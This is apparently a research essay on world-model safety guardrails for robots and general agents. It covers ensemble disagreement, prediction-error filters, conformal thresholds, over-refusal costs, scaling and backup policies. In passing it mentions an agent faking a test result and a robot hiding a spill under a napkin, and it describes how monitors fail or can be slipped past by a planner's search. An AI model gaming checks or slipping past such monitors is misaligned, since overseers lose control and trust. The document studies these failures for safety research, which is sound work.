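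Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't solve this problem, because predictors that all ignore the block's motion won't disagree about it. Training on many floors would probably fix the problem for floors. But training doesn't push a predictor to represent anything that stays constant throughout, and one of those things may change after deployment.

This result comes from one task and three predictors, which were trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model they copied. The published model did not account for the block's motion either, so short training doesn't explain that part of the result.

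On the normal floor, disagreement also correlated with the error in one-step predictions of the block's position, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and prediction error when a simulated cheetah followed its task policy, and 0.03 when it acted at random. In other tests the correlation was 0.42 for LeWorldModel and 0.78 for another model. Disagreement can therefore help an agent identify the harder familiar cases, but it is much less reliable for detecting that the rules have changed.

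### Imagined futures that return to familiar ground

A planner looks many steps ahead, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between predictors over such chains in four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They trained five models per task with different random seeds, each with an ensemble of five predictors. For each model, they chose ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states, generated imagined 50-step trajectories, and carried out the same actions in the simulator.

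Disagreement began high for the unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, while the predicted body positions moved further and further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the predictions drift towards states that are common in the training data. An imagined cheetah that starts in an awkward posture might return to its usual gait within a few steps, although the same actions leave the simulated animal on its back. Disagreement is low for the usual gait because the training data contain many examples of it.

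Predicted rewards were also too high. The familiar states came largely from a policy that had learned to do the task well, so predicted trajectories that drifted towards them appeared successful. A guardrail's predicted costs could be too low for the same reason. Recordings of competent work contain few accidents, so predictions that drift towards familiar states would tend to understate the cost of a plan that leads somewhere new. This is an inference, since the experiments included no guardrail.

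Berger and colleagues tested two versions of the recurrent state-space model, a family that includes UNISafe and learns partly by reconstructing images. They suspect that this type of training causes the drift. If so, LeCun's JEPA, which is trained without reconstruction, might avoid it. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence that the drift occurs as qualitative.

Results from other families are mixed. In Khan and Šiljak's model, disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps, so there was no such drift. But the correlation between disagreement and the true error fell from 0.56 at the first step to about 0.2 by the fifteenth. Vakalis found that predictions moved towards the training data, but couldn't establish the full pattern. The drift may be limited to certain models, but in Khan and Šiljak's experiments as well as Berger's, disagreement was a poor guide to the error of long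 predictions, which a planner needs to assess slow harms.

### Checking predictions against the next picture

A robot that acts in small steps can compare each prediction with the next picture and measure how wrong it was. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal built a safety filter on this comparison. Their simulated car learned from 1,500 recordings at normal speed and then had to cross a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle when it used the plain latent filter, UNISafe or ACoFi.

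UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the moment of collision. Cao and Bansal also mapped the disagreement across the arena for several headings, and it was not noticeably higher on the slippery patch. The car's positions and actions there were familiar, and only their consequences had changed, as was the case with Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

ACoFi failed for a different reason. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, designed it to become stricter when the safety value turns out lower than expected. Before action $a_t$, the filter estimates the safety value $Q(z_t,a_t)$. After the next picture arrives, it calculates an updated estimate and a score:

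$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z_t),\,V(z_{t+1})\},\qquad s_t=\max\{Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t,\;0\}$$

If the filter predicted 0.4 and the updated estimate is 0.1, the score is 0.3, and the filter requires a larger margin from then on. If the updated estimate is 0.5, the score is zero. In the slippery patch, the score stayed at zero for several steps because the car appeared to be getting safer. Both estimates came from networks that had learned how much room the car needs at its old speed. ACoFi was in effect checking whether its safety estimates agreed with each other, which they can do even when they are wrong.

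Huriot and colleagues reported that, in a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, ACoFi reduced the average number of unsafe steps from 140 with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54, depending on the setting. However, they counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value fell below zero, so the evaluation relied on the same function as the filter.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ and the latent state $z_t$ that the encoder produces from the new picture. It uses recent distances to set a radius $q$, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

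$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|,\qquad \bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q}V(z)$$

In a simplified example, the latent state is the car's distance from an obstacle in metres, and the safety value is that distance minus 0.3. The model predicts that the car will be 0.8 metres away after the next step. With a radius of 0.05, the lowest safety value is 0.45, and the car drives on. In the slippery patch, the radius might grow to 0.45. The lowest value is then 0.05, below a threshold of 0.1, so the backup policy takes over. In the experiment, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car past the obstacle. A cap on the radius limits how far the search goes into latent states that correspond to nothing physical.

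Cao and Bansal next tested a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In ordinary runs, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then disturbed the timing of the model's predictions or gave it old pictures. Under these disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi, although more runs went unfinished. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled.

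The researchers tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 120 recorded throws, half of which had missed, with each filter, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that had missed. When the arm jerked the tomato out, the plain filter and ACoFi rescued few. UNISafe did well in that case because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. When the model received pictures ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second, the new filter still rescued many throws, twice as many as the next best filter.

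That last comparison rests on only 20 missed throws. It also favours the new filter, which measures the mismatch between prediction and observation that old pictures create. But there is other evidence for observed error. Khan and Šiljak, who had no competing filter to promote, found that observed error doubled on their slippery floor while disagreement fell.

A filter that relies on observed error can still miss danger, because the error covers only what the encoder keeps. In the two-variable system that Toso and colleagues analysed, the prediction error was zero while the discarded quantity grew out of control, so this filter would not have reacted. The filter also searches for danger with the old safety value $V$. If $V$ does not rate a wet counter as dangerous, a wider search may not find the danger.

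### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

All these filters need a threshold that separates acceptable scores from worrying ones. Conformal calibration sets it from held-out examples. Suppose the kitchen robot has 19 recorded errors in the mug's predicted position and needs a limit that the next error will exceed at most 10 per cent of the time. The limit is the 18th smallest error, perhaps 8 millimetres. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It exceeds 8 millimetres only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance.

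The argument doesn't require knowing how the errors are distributed, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But it does assume exchangeability, which means that the new case and the old ones were equally likely to have come in any order. Kim and colleagues, who calibrated their spill filter this way, state that their limit on accepted spills holds only under this assumption. An agent that plans can violate the assumption in at least four ways.

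Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters on random actions, but a planner does not choose actions at random. They leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes. They set the limit for hazardous actions that get past the filter at 2 per cent. At that rate, if a planner can keep proposing alternatives until the filter accepts one, and it proposes 50 hazardous actions whose scores are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent.

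When the filter takes over, it also moves the robot into situations that don't appear in calibration data recorded without interventions. Cao and Bansal list this among the limits of their guarantee.

Other people may also react to the agent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps a safety distance from a pedestrian. Recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what happens when the car accelerates. The method therefore changes the car's behaviour gradually, recalibrates after each change and adds a margin for the pedestrian's possible response. If calibration gives 1.2 metres and the next change in driving could alter the pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 metres, the car plans with 1.4 metres. This is sensible for traffic, but it requires a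 known limit on how strongly people react, and nobody has such a limit for a hospital's suppliers or the traders in a market.

Finally, calibration examples can't represent a new kind of hazard, so a threshold set from recorded spills gives no guarantee about fires. Even for known hazards, the guarantee is an average, which is how Mootz and colleagues' filter could meet its overall limit and still accept many hazards involving the block. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual situation.

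### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by adjusting the threshold after every outcome. The adaptive version replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a number $\alpha_t$ that changes as follows:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=0.05$ and the 19 stored errors held fixed for simplicity, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.055 and raises the limit from the 18th smallest error to the largest. A second miss in a row lowers $\alpha_t$ to 0.01. No stored error is large enough for that level, so the limit becomes infinite and the robot has to treat every prediction as unreliable. Each success raises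 $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, however the world changes, the share of misses after $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

In the example this is $19/T$, or 19 percentage points after 100 steps and about 2 after 1,000. They tested the method on stock prices, using ranges meant to contain the next day's volatility 90 per cent of the time. The fixed method failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target. This is encouraging for a general agent, because the adaptive method needed no outside signal that a crisis had begun.

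The guarantee limits how many misses occur but not when. If every tenth movement brings the mug close to the guest, all the misses could fall on those movements and the robot would still meet its 10 per cent target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves the bounds for shorter periods, but they still limit only the average miss rate over each period. The method also can't adjust until each outcome has been observed.

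Cao and Bansal combine both forms of calibration, and their settings show how weak the resulting guarantee can be. For the tomato throws, it guarantees that in at least 75 per cent of runs, the prediction error will exceed the search radius in at most 45 per cent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over time. Over 100 steps, the allowance raises that limit to 62 per cent. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not missed throws, and it assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The evidence that the filter works therefore comes almost entirely from the experiments.

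### The price of avoiding the unfamiliar

One response to unreliable predictions is to avoid anything unfamiliar. UNISafe does this, but it leaves more runs unfinished in the block-plucking task. Cao and Bansal found that it stalled more severely with the globe and the vase. UNISafe kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and repeatedly handed control to the backup policy, which left the arm stuck in states it couldn't recover from. They suspect that disagreement is more common in richer tasks, which have more contacts and more possible movements. If so, the problem would probably be worse for an agent with an open-ended job.

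Huriot and colleagues make a related criticism, that UNISafe keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions even when they are harmless. Their own filter, ACoFi, also greatly reduced performance. In the driving task, the car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi's strictest setting. Most of the drop came from using any filter, and the adaptive threshold added comparatively little.

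When Mootz and colleagues lowered the share of accepted hazards from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16 to 28 per cent for the filter with the separate safety encoder, and from 30 to 67 per cent for the filter on the planner's latent state. Good information about the hazard therefore greatly reduces the extra refusals that a stricter limit causes, but does not eliminate them.

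Small refusal rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that stops at every unfamiliar step will complete a 50-step task without interruption 61 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of steps are unfamiliar, and 8 per cent of the time if 5 per cent are. This assumes the steps are independent, but real interruptions would probably cluster in a few difficult tasks. Still, an agent whose customers value it for handling new situations will often encounter unfamiliar steps, and its operators will be under pressure to relax the threshold for stopping.

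A designer could make the agent pause less often by having it be cautious only where an unfamiliar outcome might be serious. A new font on an invoice and a new drug on a prescription may be equally unfamiliar, but only the drug calls for a pause. To tell them apart, the agent has to estimate roughly what could go wrong using the same world model whose predictions are in doubt.

### Where observed error would help a general agent

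An agent can compare its predictions with outcomes without a list of hazards, so this check carries over to general agents better than most remedies used in robotics. It suits cases where harm builds up over several steps and feedback is quick. If a chemical reactor warms faster than the model predicted, the agent has evidence that the model is wrong before the temperature becomes dangerous. An agent that writes software can compare the predicted and actual results of each test, often within seconds.

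Observed prediction error comes too late to prevent a single irreversible act. When an agent sends a payment to a fraudster, the first large error may appear after the money has gone. The same problem arises when effects are delayed. The hospital agent's letters, for example, produce complaints only after 90 days.

Recent accuracy can even mislead. In Cao and Bansal's filter, the search radius depends on errors observed during the current run. An agent that has just filled in a series of forms correctly would have a small radius when it drafts its first legal threat, even though its model might be much worse at that task. Designers could keep separate error records for each type of task, but a type the agent has never attempted would have no record. The filter already uses the maximum radius until it has collected some errors. Applying this rule to every new type of task would partly solve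 the problem by making the agent most cautious on its first attempts.

### Asking people

An agent that detects a problem has options besides stopping. Khan and Šiljak mention replanning, slowing down and asking for help. Asking is more practical for a general agent than for most robots, because many office decisions can wait an hour for an answer, whereas a robot trying to catch a falling mug has to act immediately.

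It is hard to decide when the agent should ask. If disagreement triggers the question, the agent will ask about the new lamp but not the ice. Frequent false alarms would also wear people out. A hospital agent that makes 200 decisions a day and asks about 5 per cent of them would ask the staff ten questions, which is manageable. If it asked as often as UNISafe overrode actions in the block task, it would ask about 75 questions a day, and people would probably start approving its decisions without much thought.

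A simple alternative is for the agent to ask a person before every payment above a certain size, every deletion and every message that leaves the organisation. This rule doesn't use an uncertainty estimate, so it works even when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. But it covers only the listed types of action, and the person needs information from outside the agent. If the agent wrongly predicts a harmless result and shows the person only that prediction, the person approves the action.

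People can also interrupt a robot without being asked. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) labels a run unsafe if a person stopped it and safe otherwise, then learns where the robot's policy goes wrong from the states where the stopped runs ended. This can label hazards that nobody wrote down in advance. The method requires an observer who recognises the danger in time, which is realistic for a robot arm but much less so for an agent that sends hundreds of messages an hour.

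### Reasoning about its own ignorance

A general agent might instead work out what it doesn't know. LeCun's planner can consider several possible futures, but only those to which the model already gives some probability. If the model has never represented slippery floors, none of the futures will contain a slide, and preparing for the worst of them won't help.

Khan and Šiljak point to methods that estimate hidden conditions from recent experience. One walking robot infers friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of its own movements. Other systems keep a range of possible values for such conditions, which gives an explicit estimate of their uncertainty about how the world works. Khan and Šiljak haven't yet tested whether these methods would make disagreement useful in their model. The methods also learn mainly about conditions that varied during training.

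Broader knowledge could fill some of the gaps. An agent that has only driven in summer may still have read that roads freeze, and the vision-language model that slowed a simulated car on snow used general knowledge in roughly this way. To apply such knowledge to a prediction, the agent must recognise that its estimate of the stopping distance assumes a dry road and that nobody has checked the road. This is probably the best hope for a general agent, because it could cover hazards missing from the agent's own recordings. The robot experiments can't show how reliably it would work, since their models had no such knowledge.

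Designers can test parts of this ability before deployment. Khan and Šiljak recommend checking whether the quantity that should make a model uncertain can be identified from its inputs. Testers could use the hospital's paired case files here too, by removing the line about consent and measuring whether the agent's uncertainty about sending a diagnosis rises. If it stays the same or falls, the agent's confidence doesn't justify letting it send the letter without asking.

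## Would a larger and more general world model remove these failures?

Most of the world models in these experiments learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings of one robot doing one job. A general agent's model would learn from far more data, so an advocate of guardrail costs can argue that many of the failures came from small datasets and would disappear with larger ones.

Robot logs contain few accidents because operators try to avoid them, but public video shows many dropped mugs, skidding cars and kitchen fires. A model trained on such video could predict a spill long before it controlled a kitchen robot. Varied training data also stops a model from ignoring conditions that never change in a narrow dataset, such as the floor in Khan and Šiljak's recordings. From text, a model could learn about hazards that no camera shows, such as the poisonous gas that some cleaning products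 give off when mixed.

### Finding and filling the gaps

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, provide the best experimental support for this argument. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games. They then studied its hallucinations, meaning predictions that look plausible but don't match what would really happen, and found three kinds:

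- **Misread scenes.** Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may place the agent and the goal correctly but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Ignored actions.** The model predicts nearly the same future whatever the agent does. A guardrail would then give every plan nearly the same cost.
- **Diverging futures.** Errors build up until something impossible happens, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

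Hansen and Wang built a detector for each kind. The first turns a predicted latent state into a picture, encodes the picture back into a latent state and measures how much the two states differ. The model refines each prediction in several steps, and the second detector measures how much the prediction still changes in the later ones. The third repeats the prediction from different random starting noise and measures the spread. All three scores rise when a scene contains a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of movement in the task.

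On 9,000 held-out sequences, each detector's score had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the predicted video. The correlation for Khan and Šiljak's ensemble was only 0.56 on its normal floor, though they measured a different kind of error. But the 9,000 sequences came from the same 200 tasks as the training data, with their usual physics, so the 0.80 is weak evidence that the scores would still track error after a change such as a slippery floor.

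The three kinds of hallucination have a common cause, according to Hansen and Wang, which is that the model has had too little data from some situations. In their dataset, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26 per cent of the video frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7 per cent. Continuing the training with every task drawn equally often improved all three scores, at no extra cost. They also collected new data for ten tasks that the model had never encountered. At first its predictions for these were worse than simply repeating the last frame. A planner then used the first detector to look for actions whose outcomes the model would probably get wrong, and carried them out to record what really happened. Fifty recordings per task were enough to make a clear difference:

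| New recordings for the ten tasks | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Robot does nothing | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen by the detector | 0.33 |
| Expert actions | 0.36 |
| Human play | 0.36 |
| All of these combined | 0.39 |

Uninformative recordings were worse than none, so more data is not always better. The detector came within about 10 per cent of the expert without any expert's help, which is promising for settings where an agent can practise. But the method sends the agent where its predictions are wrong, and a hospital could allow that only in simulation. Hansen and Wang also say they don't know whether their findings hold for much larger models or real robots.

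One of the paper's side experiments supports the optimists more directly. Its own image encoder scored 38.9 decibels on a standard quality scale when reproducing pictures from familiar tasks, but only 17.1 on new tasks. Wan 2.1, a publicly available encoder with far broader training, scored 36.5 and 36.6. The broader training had removed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. However, a picture that scores well overall may still lack a detail that a guardrail needs.

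### A pretrained encoder on a two-armed robot

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use such a broad encoder to detect failures on a real robot. The robot plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it from more than 7,000 miles away, and its most common failure is dropping the cable. They took NVIDIA's pretrained image encoder and added a small world model, with about 570,000 parameters, trained only on successful runs. The small model predicts a range of possible next states instead of a single one, and a wide range triggers an alarm.

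The alarm caught 95 per cent of the failed runs and correctly passed 88 per cent of the normal ones. Its overall accuracy was 92 per cent, against 89 per cent for the best rival, which had about 10 million parameters. In one recording, the uncertainty rose sharply just before the grippers dropped the cable. But the test set had only nine failures and seven normal runs, so one more mistake would change the percentages considerably. The system only raises an alarm, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could have prevented the drop.

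Ward and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, much like Khan and Šiljak's. The model's uncertainty was generally higher when they halved the friction or removed it, whereas Khan and Šiljak's predictors agreed more closely on a slippery floor. The results may be compatible, because Ward and colleagues scored each run by its highest smoothed uncertainty. A block that slid into an unusual position could therefore raise the score even if the slide itself hadn't increased the model's uncertainty. The score also rose when they changed the block's colour, and they warn that harmless changes may cause false alarms.

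Foundation models therefore look useful for monitoring, where a human or a backup system acts on the alarm. *Foresight* (2026) reports similar success on longer tasks, using latent states predicted by a V-JEPA-type model. V-JEPA is a family of large video models from Meta. Both studies used conformal calibration for their alarms, so their limits on false alarms hold only while conditions resemble the calibration data.

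### How far ahead large models can plan

A guardrail needs the model to predict the results of plans, which is harder than noticing that a run is going wrong. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video, then a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and moved a cup to a new place in 80 per cent.

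It did this by planning one step ahead. To move the cup, it needed two extra pictures of intermediate stages, and it switched between them on a fixed schedule. Each step could move the hand by at most 13 centimetres because larger movements were too unlike the training data. According to *V-JEPA 2*, planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

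Sixteen months later, a Meta team tested how much of this scale could fix. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The encoder stayed the same throughout. They measured each model's average error over nine predicted steps in scenes it had not encountered, and found that the best error at each level of training compute follows the curve

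$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\,\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training; $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants; and $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001, which is unusually precise for a claim about the benefits of scale.

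The curve also shows the limit of adding compute. With the constants for real-robot data, raising compute from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ operations lowers the error from about 0.234 to 0.223, and the curve's floor, $E$, is 0.218. Zholus and colleagues conclude that more progress will probably need more varied data rather than just more parameters. But $E$ itself fell when they trained the models on their own predictions over ten steps instead of two, so it isn't a fixed limit.

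New abilities appeared in a consistent order as compute grew. In simulation, models could move the hand to a target from about $10^{20}$ operations, reach around an obstacle from about $10^{21}$, and push an object towards a target from about $10^{22}$. Before the ten-step training, small models often beat larger ones at the obstacle task. On a real arm that received only a picture of the final goal, success rose with size but fell with the length of the task:

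| Task | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 60% | 67% |
| Lift it | 30% | 50% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 21% | 27% |

RoboJEPA was tested without the intermediate pictures, so these figures don't show that it is worse than V-JEPA 2 at moving objects. But even the largest model of this kind, trained to predict ten steps ahead (about two seconds on this robot), usually failed at a task that takes a person a few seconds.

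A better design may help more than a larger model. On a set of robot-arm tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) compared V-JEPA 2.1, which represents a scene as a grid of patches, with a version that represents it as separate objects. The object-based version raised success from 35 to 86 per cent across the tasks, and from 0 to 77 per cent on placing an object. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models, with the upper ones predicting further ahead in less detail. It plans better than a single-level model and uses less computation, but it has not yet controlled a physical robot. Its upper levels also drop fast-changing features that they can't predict, so a guardrail at those levels would miss them too.

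### When better predictions don't improve the plan

Zholus and colleagues found that lower prediction error was associated with better planning, but other studies have found a much weaker connection. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) continued training six released models in three ways. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the planner made significantly better choices in only 7. In one case, which involved moving a cube, the error fell by 23 per cent and the planner changed its choice in 80 per cent of situations. The new choice was better in 13 per cent of situations and worse in 16 per cent.

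Lower prediction error can fail to improve planning, because removing an error that affected every plan equally leaves their ranking the same. In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the regularizer that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out. The states collapsed, so prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning got worse on every task.

Several smaller studies agree. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel, and the two with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions on distant goals. The three versions also differed in how many past images they received, which might explain the result. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) adjusted models until their errors over five steps were similar, and their success rates still differed. In *Learning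 Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), longer training improved planning on robot data, larger models helped only in some versions, and more data made no clear difference.

All these studies tested costs for reaching a goal, and a guardrail that is a hard constraint would behave differently. Suppose three plans have true guardrail costs of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and the limit is 0.5. If the model underestimates each cost by 0.2, the ranking stays the same, but the second plan scores 0.4 and is wrongly allowed. Removing this shared error wouldn't help a planner that only ranks plans, but the constraint would then correctly reject the second plan. More training might therefore help guardrails in some cases where it doesn't help goal-seeking.

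Lu and colleagues also found that extra search soon stopped helping when the planner relied on predictions, but kept helping when they supplied the true outcomes. Combining the scores of three separately trained models, with a penalty for disagreement, worked better than extra search. On the block-pushing task, it raised success from 89.6 to 92.0 per cent, while success was 89.3 per cent when one model compared three times as many plans. However, combining the scores can't correct a mistake that all three models share.

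### Evidence from language models

Language models contain much of the general knowledge on which the optimistic argument relies. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they predict the consequences of actions, using questions about small grid worlds with doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. A program tracks the exact state of each world, so it can mark every answer automatically. Some questions only require reading the current scene, while causal questions require predicting what will happen next. In the harder causal levels, notice boards contradict what the model has observed.

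| Model | Errors in reading the scene | Errors on causal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% |

Between the weakest and the strongest of these models, errors in reading the scene almost disappeared, while causal errors fell by less than a fifth. A guardrail depends on predicting consequences, so it needs the ability that improved less. Even with extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 made causal errors 25.2 per cent of the time. However, Liu and colleagues published these results in May 2026, and the much stronger models released since then may do better. The notice boards also test whether a model trusts misleading text, so not every causal error is a failure to predict.

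*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found a similar limit in a more practical task. Language models had to judge which machine-learning solutions would work better before anyone ran them. Among Qwen models, accuracy improved little between 30 billion and a trillion parameters.

The strongest agents of late 2026 are built on language models and have no separate fixed cost module that scores predicted outcomes, so their failures are only indirect evidence about LeCun's proposal. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave models the command-line records of an agent doing software tasks and asked questions about them. The models had trouble recognising when a record didn't contain enough information for an answer. An agent that plans from incomplete records would need to recognise such gaps before it trusted a low guardrail cost.

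Agents can also misbehave without making a wrong prediction. An agent that fakes a test result may be right that the test will pass, just as the kitchen robot was right that a napkin would hide the spill. A better world model would make such an agent more effective at cheating unless its objective also improved.

### Lower error against stronger search

As AI systems grow, their average prediction error falls. But developers also let them choose from more kinds of action, plan further ahead and compare more plans, and each of these gives the remaining errors more chances to cause a failure.

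Searching more plans is a small problem if the model's errors are modest and evenly spread. In the example where every plan would scald the guest, the lowest of 1,000 predicted costs averaged 0.03 when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3. If a larger model cut that standard deviation by a third, to 0.2, the planner would have to compare about a million plans, a thousand times as many, before the lowest prediction again averaged 0.03.

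Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts most plans perfectly but wrongly rates one plan in 1,000 as safe. A planner that compares 100 plans has a 10 per cent chance of meeting at least one of these. A larger model that makes this mistake for only one plan in 10,000 has a tenth of the average error, but if its planner compares 10,000 plans, the chance rises to 63 per cent. Hansen and Wang found that hallucinations concentrate in situations with little data, which suggests that real errors are at least partly of this kind.

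Longer plans are even harder to offset, because the safe-horizon formula requires an error about a hundred times smaller for a horizon ten times longer. RoboJEPA's error fell by only about 5 per cent with the last tenfold increase in compute. The two aren't directly comparable, since the formula uses worst-case error and RoboJEPA's curve shows average error, but the curve gives no sign of gains as large as the formula requires.

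A larger and more general world model will probably remove failures involving hazards that are common, visible and quick, such as spills and collisions, because data about them is plentiful and the model can predict only a short time ahead. It is much less likely to remove failures involving rare or delayed harms, particularly when the agent can take a new kind of action.

Researchers could test this by plotting how often a plan that the planner chooses and the guardrail accepts proves hazardous in a simulator, rather than plotting average error as RoboJEPA does. They would hold fixed the share of safe plans that the guardrail refuses, since a guardrail that refuses everything never accepts a hazard. They would first enlarge only the world model, then enlarge it while also increasing the number of plans, the horizon and the range of actions. If accepted hazards still became rarer in the second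 case, enlarging the model would be removing failures faster than the harder planning problem adds them.

In the test, each planner would have to generate its own plans. Lu and colleagues compared models on a fixed set of plans, which isolates the effect of better predictions but excludes any plan that only a stronger planner would find. The test should also include hazards missing from the training data. If the model has learned from much of the internet, researchers might have to invent such hazards, for example by simulating a liquid that becomes slippery only after it dries.

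To find out why a hazard got through, they could adapt a measure from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), which counts only errors in the quantities that a decision depends on. In that study, models with nearly identical total error differed widely in planning success, which the narrower measure tracked closely. For the kitchen robot's spill guardrail, they would measure the error in the predicted amount of coffee outside the mug.

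## Does a general agent have a safe action to fall back on?

A guardrail can correctly predict harm and still fail to prevent it. When every available plan is unsafe, a penalty makes the planner choose the least bad one, and a hard constraint leaves it with no plan. Designers of robotic safety filters try to avoid such situations by having the filter permit only states from which some known behaviour can keep the robot safe.

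Mootz and colleagues call the states that meet this condition the recoverable set:

$$\mathcal C=\{x:\ x_0,\dots,x_H\notin\mathcal F,\ x_H\in\mathcal T\}$$

Here $x_0=x$ is the present state, $x_1$ to $x_H$ are the states that follow if the backup policy takes over, and $\mathcal F$ is the failure set. The backup has to avoid $\mathcal F$ for $H$ steps and finish in $\mathcal T$, a set of resting states. $\mathcal T$ contains no failure states and is invariant under the backup policy, meaning that a system in $\mathcal T$ stays there as long as the backup runs. In the maze, the backup brakes the ball for ten actions. In all 2,500 braking runs checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards.

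### Braking, step by step

A car is moving at speed $v$ towards a fixed obstacle at distance $d$, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so its recoverable set consists of the states with

$$d>\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 12.5 metres away. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, the safety filter checks the next action and accepts it only if the car would still have room to stop afterwards. Driving on for one step leaves 11.5 metres, and a second step leaves 10.5, so the filter accepts both. A third would leave only 9.5 metres, so the filter rejects it and brakes. The car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

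The filter looked only one step ahead, and this was enough because braking never uses up the spare distance. After braking for a time $\Delta t$, the speed is $v-a\Delta t$ and the obstacle is $v\Delta t-\tfrac12a\Delta t^2$ closer. The stopping distance has shrunk by exactly the same amount:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{(v-a\Delta t)^2}{2a}=v\,\Delta t-\tfrac12a\,\Delta t^2$$

The car therefore stays in the recoverable set while it brakes. Accepted actions also keep it there, because the filter rejects any action that would take it out. Mootz and colleagues prove this for any backup that ends in an invariant resting set, provided the same state and action always lead to the same next state.

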